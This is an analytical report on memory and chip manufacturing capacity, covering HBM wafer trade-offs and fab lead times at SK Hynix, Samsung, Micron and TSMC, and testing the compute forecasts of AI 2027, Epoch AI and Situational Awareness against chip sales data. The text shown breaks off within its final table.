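If a unit of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as four units of ordinary memory, doubling HBM output from 9 to 18 units removes 36 units of ordinary memory. Doubling it again would remove another 72, but only 55 would remain.

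In practice the source runs out sooner, because AI servers need ordinary memory as well. Each central processor in Nvidia's next server racks has 1,536 gigabytes of it, up from 512. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projects that data centres will take roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply almost the same split, with consumer devices taking about 28% of DRAM. If consumers received no DRAM at all, which would require the world to stop making phones and PCs, the freed wafers would roughly double HBM output, multiplying it by 2.1 at a ratio of three and by 1.8 at a ratio of four.

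A 25% fall in consumer shipments would save memory equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand, but converting the wafers would yield only 20% to 27% more HBM. Chiam and colleagues expect shipments to fall by 10% to 15% and think the memory makers have already planned for that.

### Why the motive to convert weakened in 2026

Memory makers moved wafers to HBM because it earned them more. Ordinary memory then became so scarce that its price rose sharply. Reuters, citing TrendForce, reported that some products cost over 300% more in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. HBM prices could not rise as fast because suppliers mostly agree on them in advance. By December 2025, Micron had settled the price and volume of its entire 2026 HBM supply.

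If HBM needs three times the wafers per bit, it has to sell for three times the price per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer. If a contract fixes the HBM price per bit at six times the current price of ordinary memory, an HBM wafer earns twice as much as an ordinary one, before the cost of stacking. If the price of ordinary memory then doubles, the two wafers earn the same. If it quadruples (a 300% rise), the HBM wafer earns half as much as the ordinary one.

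By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that profit margins on ordinary memory were close to or above those on contracted HBM. They concluded that customers who wanted more HBM would have to pay more than the contract price. That seems to be happening for 2027. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, cites industry sources who think prices could more than double. Micron has signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM and expects much higher prices to narrow the profit gap with ordinary DRAM, according to 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*. If the gap only narrows, memory makers will still be somewhat reluctant to convert lines to HBM.

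Long contracts may also make conversion harder. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung* that Samsung is putting 60% to 70% of its memory capacity into binding multiyear agreements. SK Hynix's agreements typically last five years, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion*. If a supplier has promised ordinary memory under such a contract, it can't switch those wafers to HBM when prices change.

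### SK Hynix's M15X

SK Hynix originally planned M15X, its plant in Cheongju, to make flash memory. It began construction in October 2022 and stopped in April 2023 because of the downturn (The Korea Times, 2024). On 24 April 2024 the board approved the plant again, this time as a DRAM fab to meet demand for HBM, and work resumed within days. The company planned to spend 5.3 trillion won ($3.85 billion) on the building and more than 20 trillion won in total over the long term.

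In mid-2024 SK hynix planned mass production for the third quarter of 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Invests 103 Trillion Won Over 5 Years*. It had opened the fab ahead of schedule by October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025), and scheduled the first wafers for February 2026. In July it said it had brought mass production forward.

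The first wafers came about 22 months after approval, roughly as fast as at a good Taiwanese logic fab. But SK Hynix had already excavated the site for the flash plant, according to KED Global. Construction took about 28 months, counting the six months of work before the suspension. If the ramp takes one to two years, as at TSMC, M15X will reach full output between February 2027 and February 2028, 34 to 46 months after approval.

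Without the year-long halt, the building could have been ready around the beginning of 2025, although SK Hynix would still have had to change its plans from flash to DRAM.

M15X adds surprisingly little HBM capacity for its cost. TrendForce's *SK hynix at Full Throttle for HBM Expansion* (2025) cites a Korean report that the fab, once fully operational, would raise SK Hynix's HBM capacity 20% to 30% above its February 2025 level. Converting existing lines added several times as much to the whole industry's capacity in 2024 alone.

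### The Yongin fabs and M17

SK Hynix's next DRAM plant is the first of four large fabs at Yongin, south of Seoul. The board approved it in July 2024 and work began in February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster*. The first cleanroom was due in May 2027, but SK Hynix has moved the date up to February 2027, 31 months after approval.

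Hornbeck (2026) reports in *SK Hynix to open cleanroom at Yongin fab two months early* that machine installation should start in the second quarter of 2027. At M15X, about four months passed between the opening and the planned first wafers. The same interval at Yongin would give first wafers around June 2027, 35 months after approval. Any trouble with the machines would push that into the second half of the year.

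The fab will also start small. *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company began ordering machines in July 2026 and that the first batch should support about 20,000 wafers a month. Analysts cited by Reuters think the whole fab will eventually match the company's complex at Icheon, which contains several factories. TrendForce's *SK Hynix Commits Additional USD 15 Billion* (2026) describes a second round of funding, approved in February 2026, that pays for five more cleanrooms by the end of 2030. The fab almost certainly can't reach full output before then, so the time from its original approval to full output is at least 77 months.

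Bank of America's analysts estimate that by 2028 SK Hynix may add only a sixth of the memory capacity it planned, according to TechNews' *實際產能僅計畫 1/6？* (2026). The small first installation at Yongin makes a large shortfall plausible, but one sixth is a pessimistic estimate, and the company has accelerated several projects.

In August 2026, SK Hynix approved two more fabs for 54.3 trillion won, or about $38 billion. TechRepublic's *SK hynix Approves $38 Billion Memory Expansion as AI Demand Strains Supply* (2026) gives the schedules:

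- Y2, the second Yongin fab, will make DRAM, including HBM. Construction starts in July 2027 and the first cleanroom opens in June 2029, 34 months after approval.
- M17, in Cheongju, will make flash memory. Construction starts in February 2027 and the first cleanroom opens in December 2028, 28 months after approval.

Y2 is unlikely to produce wafers before October 2029. M17 will produce no HBM unless SK Hynix changes the plant's purpose, as it did with M15X. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint says the expansion is meant for demand from 2029 onward.

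Y2's schedule is long partly because construction starts 11 months after approval. The first cleanroom then takes 23 months, about the same as at Yongin's first fab. SK Hynix now wants to finish all four Yongin fabs by 2033 instead of 2045, but it warns that even this will not meet the AI demand it projects (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

### Samsung and Micron

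Samsung is expanding at Pyeongtaek, also south of Seoul. According to Korean press reports in TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ HBM Cleanroom Race* (2026), its P4 line was due to come online around 2026. The P5 line has three storeys and about as much floor space as P3 and P4 combined. Samsung added night shifts and built the structure at the same time as the gas and chemical systems. It aimed to finish P5's cleanroom in the third quarter of 2026 and to start operating it in late 2027, several months earlier than planned.

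That leaves 13 to 17 months between the cleanroom and operation, compared with four months at M15X. The two intervals may not end at the same point, since "operation" at P5 could mean volume production rather than the first wafers. Still, a forecaster who treats the opening of a cleanroom as the start of supply could easily be a year too early. P5 also may not make only HBM, because Samsung makes ordinary memory and logic chips at Pyeongtaek too.

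Micron is building in the United States, where its schedules are longer. Its first Idaho fab should produce its first wafers in mid-2027, slightly ahead of an earlier target. Micron announced a second Idaho fab in 2025, planned to start building it in 2026, and expects it to be operating by the end of 2028. In New York, it planned to break ground in early 2026 for supply in "2030 and beyond", about four years after construction begins.

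To get capacity sooner, Micron bought a finished fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker PSMC for roughly $2 billion, completing the purchase in early 2026. The plant already had a cleanroom for the right size of wafer, which saves more than a year compared with building one. TrendForce expects mass production in 2027 and projects that, in the second half of that year, the first phase will add capacity equal to over 10% of Micron's late-2026 total. The time from purchase to output would be 17 to 22 months, almost the same as for TSMC's conversion of a display factory in Tainan into a packaging plant.

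| Plant | Decision | First output | Months to first output | Months to full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Tongluo (purchased) | early 2026 | second half of 2027 | 17–22 | – |
| SK Hynix, M15X | April 2024 | February 2026 | 22 | 34–46 |
| SK Hynix, first Yongin fab | July 2024 | June 2027 or later | 35 or more | 77 or more |
| SK Hynix, second Yongin fab | August 2026 | October 2029 or later | 38 or more | – |
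| Micron, second Idaho fab | 2025 | end of 2028 | 39–47 | – |

*Dates after December 2026 are company targets or estimates from them.*

A memory maker that wants more DRAM wafers by the end of 2028 should have approved a fab on a new site by about January 2026. If it can find a suitable existing plant, it can still buy and convert it until a date between the end of February and the end of July 2027. It can leave new stacking lines until the spring of 2028, but they are useful only if there are wafers to stack.

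### How long the shortage might last

All three manufacturers expect the memory shortage to continue. Samsung said in July 2026 that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028. Micron expects supply to tighten further in both years, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). In October SK Hynix said the shortage could persist through 2030, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026).

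These companies have reasons to talk up the shortage. Micron's gross margin had reached 87%, and a customer who expects years of scarcity is more likely to sign a long contract. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that customers have requested more than twice as much HBM as SK Hynix can ship. But customers often ask for more than they need in a shortage, and the claim that output is sold out through 2029 includes deals still under negotiation. SK Hynix's signed agreements with 14 customers are better evidence, and they cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028.

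Others expect the market to turn sooner. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell forecasts that the gap between supply and demand will narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity expands and demand shifts (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors worry data-centre spending could end in oversupply. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak.

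The construction schedules only partly support Sigmaintell's forecast for 2027. M15X and P4 will be ramping up that year, but Tongluo, Idaho and Yongin will contribute from mid-year at the earliest, and P5 only at the end. If the shortage eases much in 2027, weaker demand will probably be the main reason. A glut in 2028 is more plausible, because most of these plants will be producing by then.

Fear of a glut also affects what gets built. SK Hynix says it will add cleanrooms and machines at its new fabs in stages as demand develops. The company halted M15X once before, when the market fell.

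### HBM growth in 2027 and 2028

The growth that existing orders allow depends on how quickly total DRAM capacity rises and how much of the increase goes to HBM. Micron forecast that the industry would ship about 20% more DRAM in 2026. Micron's own growth that year came mainly from a new process that fits more memory on each wafer, since it had no new fab ready. New plants will add capacity in 2027 and 2028, but Moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call* lists permits, shortages of skilled workers and slower gains from new processes among the limits on supply. It is therefore reasonable to assume that total capacity, measured by the ordinary memory it could make, will rise 20% a year.

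The table applies that rate to the 2026 split of 9 units of HBM and 91 of ordinary memory. Each range covers wafer ratios from four to three.

| Output of ordinary memory | HBM growth in 2027 | HBM growth in 2028 | HBM in 2028 relative to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 10% a year | ×1.5 | ×1.4 | ×2.0–2.2 |
| Stays flat | ×1.7–1.9 | ×1.5–1.6 | ×2.6–2.9 |
| Falls 10% a year | ×2.0–2.2 | ×1.5–1.6 | ×3.0–3.6 |

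HBM can grow much faster than DRAM as a whole because it starts as a small share of DRAM. This advantage shrinks as the share rises, so growth slows in 2028 in every row.

The figures for 2027 are probably somewhat high, because they are based on a constant wafer ratio. If the average ratio rises from three in 2026 to four in 2027 as HBM4 takes over, and ordinary output stays flat, HBM output grows by a factor of only 1.4. But Nvidia has lowered the memory speed it requires for its Vera Rubin systems by 13%, according to Nexithon Technologies, so more of the stacks suppliers already make can qualify. The new fabs are the main uncertainty for 2028. If total capacity grew 30% that year instead of 20%, HBM output could grow by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 with flat ordinary output. Bank of America's estimate for SK Hynix is a reason not to count on that faster capacity growth.

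Growth of about 1.5 times a year therefore fits the plants already running and on order. In December 2025, Micron forecast a similar rate for the HBM market, about 40% a year, from $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028. Those figures are for sales, so higher prices could produce much of the increase without any extra memory.

HBM output could still double in 2027 if the makers cut output of ordinary memory by 4% to 12%, or by 24% if the wafer ratio rises from three to four that year. Doubling again in 2028 would require a further cut of 29% to 52%. Ordinary output would then be lower than data centres alone used in 2026, leaving none for phones and PCs. Doubling HBM output each year would still not double the number of accelerators each year, because the memory in each one is also increasing.

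## AI 2027: a tenfold rise in computing power by the end of 2027

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Romeo Dean wrote the supplement on computing power, in which packaging and memory capacity each double every year through 2027. Dean's figures for chip production hardly depend on the AI progress described in the scenario, so a reader can test them separately.

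### What the forecast assumes

Dean estimated the world's AI computing power at 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and forecast 100 million by December 2027. The forecast implies growth of about 2.25 times a year, a factor of 1.35 from chip efficiency multiplied by 1.65 from chip production. Dean counts production in pieces of silicon the size of one H100 processor, so a chip with twice the silicon counts as two.

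| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-sized chips produced | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Computing power per chip area (H100 = 1) | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| H100-equivalents produced | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Stock at the end of the year, in H100-equivalents | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

Chips made in 2027 make up 60% of the final stock, so the forecast is sensitive to small delays. If output rises steadily through 2027, about a third of the year's production, or 20 million H100-equivalents, ships in the last three months. A three-month delay would leave the stock at about 80 million.

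The factor of 1.65 comes from Dean's estimates of growth in packaging and memory. TSMC had reportedly expanded packaging 2.5 times from 2023 to 2024, and planned growth of 1.6 times a year through 2026. Dean expected it to beat that plan and double capacity every year. HBM production had also grown 2.5 times in 2024, and SK Hynix projected growth of 1.6 times a year from then on, but Dean again assumed it would double every year. Dean divided both rates by 1.2, a figure based on judgement rather than calculation, because newer chips need more difficult packaging and taller memory stacks, which lower yields and force manufacturers to change their lines. The result is 1.67, which Dean rounds to 1.65.

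### Order cutoffs for December 2027

AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, 32 months before its target date, but fabs and packaging plants have to finish their work before the chips ship. Using Epoch AI's intervals of 16 weeks from logic die production to shipment and eight weeks from packaging to shipment, the last wafers that can count toward the target leave the fab in August 2027, 28 months after publication, and the last chips are packaged in October.

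Memory stacks also have to be ready by October, and the first ones take about half a year to make. A new memory fab therefore has to start its first wafers by about April 2027, 24 months after publication. Subtracting the lead times found for each kind of plant gives the latest dates for ordering them.

| Addition | Needed by | Lead time in months | Order cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fab at an existing site in Taiwan | August 2027 | 24–30 | February–August 2025 |
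| Logic fab in the United States | August 2027 | 44–55 | January–December 2023 |
| New packaging building in Taiwan | October 2027 | 25–31 | March–September 2025 |
| Factory converted to packaging | October 2027 | 16–22 | December 2025–June 2026 |
| Packaging machines in a finished building | October 2027 | 9–13 | September 2026–January 2027 |
| New memory fab | April 2027 | 22–35 | May 2024–June 2025 |
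| Purchased memory plant | April 2027 | 17–22 | June–November 2025 |
| Existing memory wafers switched to HBM | October 2027 | about 6 | April 2027 |

Dean published in April 2025, when there was little time left to order new buildings. A company that moved quickly could still have ordered a Taiwanese fab, a packaging building or a memory fab that month, but the plant's first output would have arrived around the cutoff for contributing to the tenfold rise. Allowing for half of a one- to two-year ramp, the latest order date for a Taiwanese fab falls between February 2024 and February 2025, before Dean published. Nearly all of the growth therefore had to come from buildings already under way, or from conversions and extra machines.

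The same dates cast doubt on a small part of the forecast that does depend on AI progress. Dean expects AI to help design specialised chips in 2027, raising that year's average efficiency from 2.2 times an H100's to 2.4 times. Complex chips usually take two or three years to design, but to contribute to this gain, a chip that AI began designing in January 2027 would have to be in volume production within about seven months. Without the gain, forecast production in 2027 falls only from 60 million to 55 million H100-equivalents, and the final stock falls to 95 million.

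### What companies had on order in April 2025

Packaging was in the best position. TSMC already had new sites under way at Zhunan, Tainan and Chiayi. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* compares two forecasts for 2025. One from August 2023 put the whole industry at 25,000 to 30,000 CoWoS wafers a month, while a model from January 2025 had TSMC alone passing 80,000 by the fourth quarter. Dean's doubling for 2025 was therefore close to what others already expected. TSMC had not ordered the machines for 2027, but it had more than a year to buy them.

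Of the memory makers' new fabs, only SK Hynix's M15X and Samsung's P4 line could help in time. The first Yongin fab and Micron's first Idaho fab will produce their first wafers around mid-2027 at the earliest, so both miss the April cutoff. M15X adds fairly little HBM capacity, so most HBM growth had to come from memory wafers the makers were using for other products.

TSMC was building logic fabs mainly for its next process, N2. Its second Arizona fab was then due in 2028, and even on its new, faster schedule it will contribute almost nothing by August 2027. The first of the new Tainan N3 fabs, which TSMC announced a year after Dean published, will add a little. If it starts volume production in April 2027 and ramps up over 18 months, it will have made about 5% of a full year's output by mid-August.

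### How much computing power the industry added

Supply has so far grown faster than Dean forecast. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from companies' revenue, their other disclosures and analysts' reports. Its quarterly figures add up to 5.3 million H100-equivalents sold in 2024, compared with Dean's 5 million. By the end of March 2025, the cumulative total since 2022 was 9.6 million, close to the 10 million Dean started from.

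Epoch AI's figures for 2025 add up to 11.2 million, almost exactly what Dean forecast. But they cover only about a month of the last quarter for Nvidia and Google, and none of it for AMD. If sales in that quarter equalled those in the third, the year's total was about 13.5 million, 23% more than Dean expected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a more cautious estimate of the world's stock, more than 15 million in January 2026, than the quarterly figures, which imply about 20 million by the end of 2025.

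Epoch AI reports that computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, which means it doubles every seven months. The estimate comes from fitting an exponential trend to quarterly sales in H100-equivalents. It is far above Dean's forecast of 2.25, but the comparison is a little unfair to the forecast because Epoch AI's period includes 2023, when new capacity grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

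Growth since 2024 is a better guide. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at about 2.5 times a year, a doubling every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown in the data, but it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any Rubin sales by the end of July. Dean's forecast has yearly production growing 2.3 times in 2026 and 2.4 times in 2027, so on this measure the industry has grown only slightly faster than forecast.

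The table assumes that production in 2026 was 2.5 times that of 2025. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year | Production, Dean | Production, from Epoch AI's data | Year-end stock, Dean | Year-end stock, from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 11 | 13.5 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 25 | 34 | 40 | 54 |

Two other figures support the estimate for 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If this refers to the whole stock, the stock rose from 16.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2025 to about 43 million a year later, passing Dean's year-end figure three months early. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.5 times Epoch AI's TPU figure for a year earlier.

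If the stock ends 2026 at 54 million, reaching 100 million takes another 46 million in 2027. That is 1.35 times the production of 2026, which matches Dean's figure for the yearly gain in chip efficiency. The industry could therefore reach the target by making the same amount of silicon in 2027 as in 2026, provided chips improve at that rate. If production grows by a factor of only 2.2 in 2026, it would have to grow by a factor of 1.7 in 2027, still well below the 2.4 in the forecast.

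These figures are for chips sold, and Epoch AI notes that data centres install chips some time after buying them. The number of chips in use will therefore reach 100 million somewhat later than the number sold.

### The 40% ceiling on wafers

Dean was less accurate about which plants would be the bottleneck. Dean estimated that AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 capacity in 2023, when those lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. Dean argued that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would use no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027, not counting new fabs, and that wafers were therefore "very unlikely" to hold back AI chips before 2028.

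The arithmetic is correct, since four doublings multiply AI's share by 16, from 2.5% to 40% or from the full 3% to 48%. Dean's central forecast would require a much smaller share, because production rises by a factor of only 8.3 between 2023 and 2027. That would take AI from 3% to 25% of 2023 capacity, or to 14% of 2027 capacity if total capacity grew by 15% a year, as Dean assumed.

AI's share rose faster than the central forecast implies. The forecast implies a share of about 7% in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers used about 12%. Epoch AI's figure includes chips that Nvidia and AMD were holding in stock, which probably explains some of the difference.

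Chiam and colleagues' estimated shares for 2026 and 2027, just under 60% and 86%, can't be compared directly with Dean's 40%, because they cover only N3 and include more than accelerators, but a rough conversion is possible. Epoch AI estimates that 3.2 to 3.5 million 3- to 5-nanometre wafers were supplied for 2025's chips, so AI's 12% was about 400,000 wafers, mostly N5. The N3 estimates imply at least 650,000 AI wafers in 2026 and about 950,000 to 1.1 million in 2027. The lower ends of the ranges below assume that AI chips stop using N5 wafers as they move to N3, and the upper ends assume that they keep using all 400,000.

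| Year | AI's wafers | Share of the 2025 supply of N5- and N3-class wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 400,000 | 12% |
| 2026 | 650,000–1.05 million | 19–33% |
| 2027 | 950,000–1.5 million | 27–47% |

AI's share of combined capacity could end up close to Dean's 40%, or below it if the total includes new fabs. Wafers became scarce anyway. Dean treated N5 and N3 as one pool, but a free N5 line can't make a chip designed for N3, and the same forecast has Nvidia moving from N5 to N3 with Rubin in late 2026.

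The other 60% was also in use. By 2026 phone and computer makers were using all the N3 capacity that AI left, and AI companies had to outbid them for it. Combined N3 and N5 capacity has grown faster than the 15% a year Dean assumed, so slow expansion was not the reason Dean's argument failed.

A separate check of N3 capacity would have revealed the problem. At Dean's efficiency of 1.22, the 13.5 million H100-equivalents of 2025 were about 11 million H100-sized chips, which used about 400,000 wafers. At the same rate, the 25 million chips forecast for 2027 need about 900,000 wafers. TSMC had reportedly reached 60,000 N3 wafers a month by the end of 2023, or 720,000 a year, which would have been too few if all accelerators moved to N3, even if TSMC made nothing else on it. TSMC therefore had to expand N3, keep many AI chips on N5, or both. The cutoff for another Taiwanese fab fell between two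 months before Dean published and four months after.

### Why supply grew faster although wafers ran short

Dividing Epoch AI's growth rate since 2024, 2.5 times a year, by Dean's 1.35 for efficiency leaves about 1.85 for chip production. That is well above Dean's 1.65 and not far below Dean's starting assumption that packaging and memory would double each year. Dean seems to have reduced that doubling too much to account for harder manufacturing. If efficiency improved at the rate Dean expected, dividing by 1.08 a year would fit the data better than dividing by 1.2.

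Dean correctly predicted that TSMC would beat its packaging plan. According to Epoch AI, packaging and memory were also the main constraints through 2025, as Dean expected.

Dean expected packaging and memory to limit 2026 production to 16 million H100-sized chips, with a large surplus of wafers. Epoch AI's growth rate implies production of about 21 million. All three kinds of plant must therefore have supported at least 21 million, including the fabs, which turned out to be a bottleneck. Dean underestimated how much packaging and memory could grow, and thought the fabs were further from their limit than they were.

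A shortage also depends on demand. If customers want 30 million chips and the plants can make 21 million, chips are scarce even if the forecast required only 16 million. Reports of a wafer shortage in 2026 therefore show that customers would have bought more chips than the plants could make, but not that AI 2027's growth was too fast.

AI also got many of its extra wafers from other customers. Dean had allowed for this in principle by assigning AI up to 40% of the combined capacity.

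### Does each layer have enough capacity?

Dean's forecast of 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027 is about 1.2 times the 21 million estimated for 2026. Because the stock of chips is ahead of schedule, the industry now needs only 19 to 21 million in 2027 to reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Dean's 25 million is still the right figure for judging the forecast because it is the stricter test.

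**Logic** has the smallest margin. If AI used 1.05 million wafers in 2026, it needs about 1.26 million in 2027. If total N3 output stays flat, AI would get about 950,000 N3 wafers and would have to keep roughly three quarters of its N5 wafers. If N3 output rises 15%, it would have to keep less than half of them. TSMC is converting N5 lines to N3, which would make it difficult for AI to keep three quarters of its N5 wafers but also makes the rise in N3 output more likely. Dean's forecast is feasible here because AI can take wafers from phones and computers and TSMC can get more N3 wafers from old lines, so it doesn't depend on any fab that TSMC has yet to order.

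**Packaging** has more room. According to equipment makers' figures, TSMC's average packaging capacity rises from about 100,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 165,000 in 2027, a factor of 1.65. Even with Dean's full reduction for difficulty, making 1.2 times as many chips requires only 1.44 times as many packaging wafers. The 2027 capacity figure assumes that TSMC reaches its target for the end of that year, and some of the machine orders were still outstanding in July 2026. In April 2025, nobody had ordered the additional packaging capacity required, but there was still time to order it. Machines ordered after about January 2027 will come too late to help.

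Whether **memory** limits chip production depends on how much each chip carries. Plants already running and on order can increase HBM output about 1.5 times in 2027, so memory per unit of silicon could rise by a quarter before there was too little HBM for 25 million chips. Nvidia's first Rubin chips stay within that limit because they have as much memory as the B300. Chiam and colleagues expect the next version, Rubin Ultra, to have about four times as much, so a rapid switch to it could make memory the bottleneck again. Nvidia could then make more of the earlier version instead. Memory makers can also switch wafers to HBM as late as about April 2027, although high prices for ordinary memory make them less willing to.

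| Layer | Verdict in April 2025 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Feasible only with wafers from other customers, more N3 from converted lines, or many AI chips staying on N5 | Feasible, with the smallest margin |
| Packaging | Needed new orders, with time to place them | Feasible if TSMC completes its machine orders for 2027 |
| Memory | Feasible by switching ordinary memory to HBM | Feasible unless memory per chip rises quickly |

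### The authors' later revisions

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that computing power had grown mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Quantitative progress across all categories ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, so the forecast for computing power did better than most of the scenario. However, the group expected growth in training compute to slow in later years.

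According to Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI that draws heavily on Dean's work, the AI Futures Project originally estimated that AI data centres would use 435 gigawatts by 2030 but now expects slower growth. The main reason is the limited supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest layers of advanced chips. In Europe 2031, annual growth in AI computing power falls from 3.4 times historically to about 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031.

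Dean had already expected wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. The revision keeps the slowdown but attributes it to the supply of lithography machines rather than the supply of fabs. This makes little difference to December 2027, because almost all chips shipped by then will come from fabs that already have their machines. It matters far more for 2030, because a chipmaker can still order a fab for that date but may not be able to get the machines to fill it.

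## Two forecasts for 2030: Epoch AI's scaling study and the trillion-dollar cluster

AI 2027 was published 32 months before its target date, barely enough time to build a fab in Taiwan. Two forecasts for 2030 were published in 2024, which left TSMC and the memory makers about six years to respond, enough to decide on and build one fab and then a second. As of December 2026, TSMC could wait more than a year to order a Taiwanese fab and still have it add to output by the end of 2030.

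### Epoch AI's study

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether the computing power used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. On that trend, a run in 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took. Epoch AI looked at power, chips, training data and communication delays, and concluded that such a run would probably be possible. It expected power to be the first obstacle to anything larger, followed by chips.

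| Input | Assumed growth per year | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 30–100% | recent expansions and TSMC's plan for 60% a year through 2026 |
| HBM | 45–60% | an analyst firm's production forecast and SK Hynix's demand forecast |
| Leading-edge wafers | 5–20% | TSMC's total capacity grew 8% a year from 2014 to 2023 |
| AI chips of a fixed size | 30–100% | the packaging and HBM rates, and sales forecasts from TSMC and AMD |

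AI chip output could grow faster than wafer output because AI chips used only a small share of wafers. Epoch AI calculated that 2 million H100s would need about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. It expected data-centre GPUs to take about 20% of all leading-edge wafers made through 2030.

The top of the range for AI chips doesn't fit these wafer assumptions. If AI's wafer use doubled every year from 71,000 in 2024, it would reach 4.6 million in 2030. Epoch AI put TSMC's combined 5- and 3-nanometre output at 2.2 million wafers a year, which would grow to between 2.9 and 6.6 million by 2030. AI would need 70% of those wafers in the best case and 155% in the worst. If its use grew by 60% a year instead, it would need 18% to 41%.

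CoWoS capacity has since grown at a rate near the top of Epoch AI's range, and TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre capacity has grown by about 25% a year, which is above the range.

Epoch AI's median estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for a single training run in 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. Epoch AI assumed that one laboratory would own 10% to 40% of the world's chips and use about 80% of those for training. If the laboratory owned 25%, the median estimate would imply 500 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and the full range would imply 100 million to 2 billion.

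The fourfold trend needs much less, almost 20 million H100-equivalents in one training run and about 100 million worldwide. Supply should reach that worldwide total around the end of 2027.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the other forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The essay *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projects that training clusters, the groups of linked chips that train one model, will keep growing tenfold every two years.

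| Year | Largest cluster, in H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | AI chips shipped worldwide, in H100-equivalents | Wafers for AI, relative to 2024 leading-edge capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions of dollars | 0.1 GW | 5–10 million | 5–10% |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | tens of millions | 25% |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 100 million | 100% |
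| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | many hundreds of millions | 400% |

In Aschenbrenner's forecast, the largest cluster grows by a factor of 3.2 each year, while total investment and wafer use double. He argued that AI revenue would justify the spending and that power would be a bigger obstacle than chips. At first, AI could take wafers from other products, and packaging and memory would be in short supply but "comparatively" easy to expand. Later, the world would need dozens of very large new fabs, and he thought the biggest obstacle to building them might be "TSMC not even trying".

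The essay's figure for 2024 is 400,000 leading-edge wafers a month, including 7-nanometre ones. AI would need four times that, which is 1.6 million a month or 19.2 million a year. At the essay's figure of 100,000 wafers a month per large fab, that is the output of 16 fabs, fewer than the dozens the essay mentions. Its price for each fab is about $20 billion, or $200 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. TSMC's original plan for Arizona cost three times as much for the same capacity. At that price, the logic fabs alone would cost $960 billion.

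But the wafer column allows for almost no improvement in the chips. At the essay's 35 H100-sized chips per wafer, 19.2 million wafers yield about 670 million chips, which matches "many hundreds of millions" of H100-equivalents only if a 2030 chip of that size is no more powerful than an H100. On Dean's figures for AI 2027, a chip of that size was already 1.64 times as powerful as an H100 in 2026. If it improved by a factor of 1.35 a year, it would be about 5.4 times as powerful by 2030. The same computing power would then need less than a fifth of the wafers, so testing the forecast by its wafers is very different from testing it by its computing power.

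### Growth required after 2026

Both forecasts can now start from 2026, when, according to Epoch AI's sales data, the industry made about 34 million H100-equivalents and the world's stock reached about 54 million. For Epoch AI's study, the table shows how fast production would have to grow, at a steady rate, for the stock to reach the required level by the end of 2030. For the essay, it shows the growth needed to reach the yearly output forecast for 2030, taking "many hundreds of millions" as 400 to 670 million. The last column removes Dean's factor of 1.35 for chip efficiency.

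| Forecast for 2030 | Growth in computing power produced, per year | Growth in silicon, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median (500 million worldwide) | ×1.54 | ×1.14 |
| Epoch AI, top of range (2 billion worldwide) | ×2.4 | ×1.8 |
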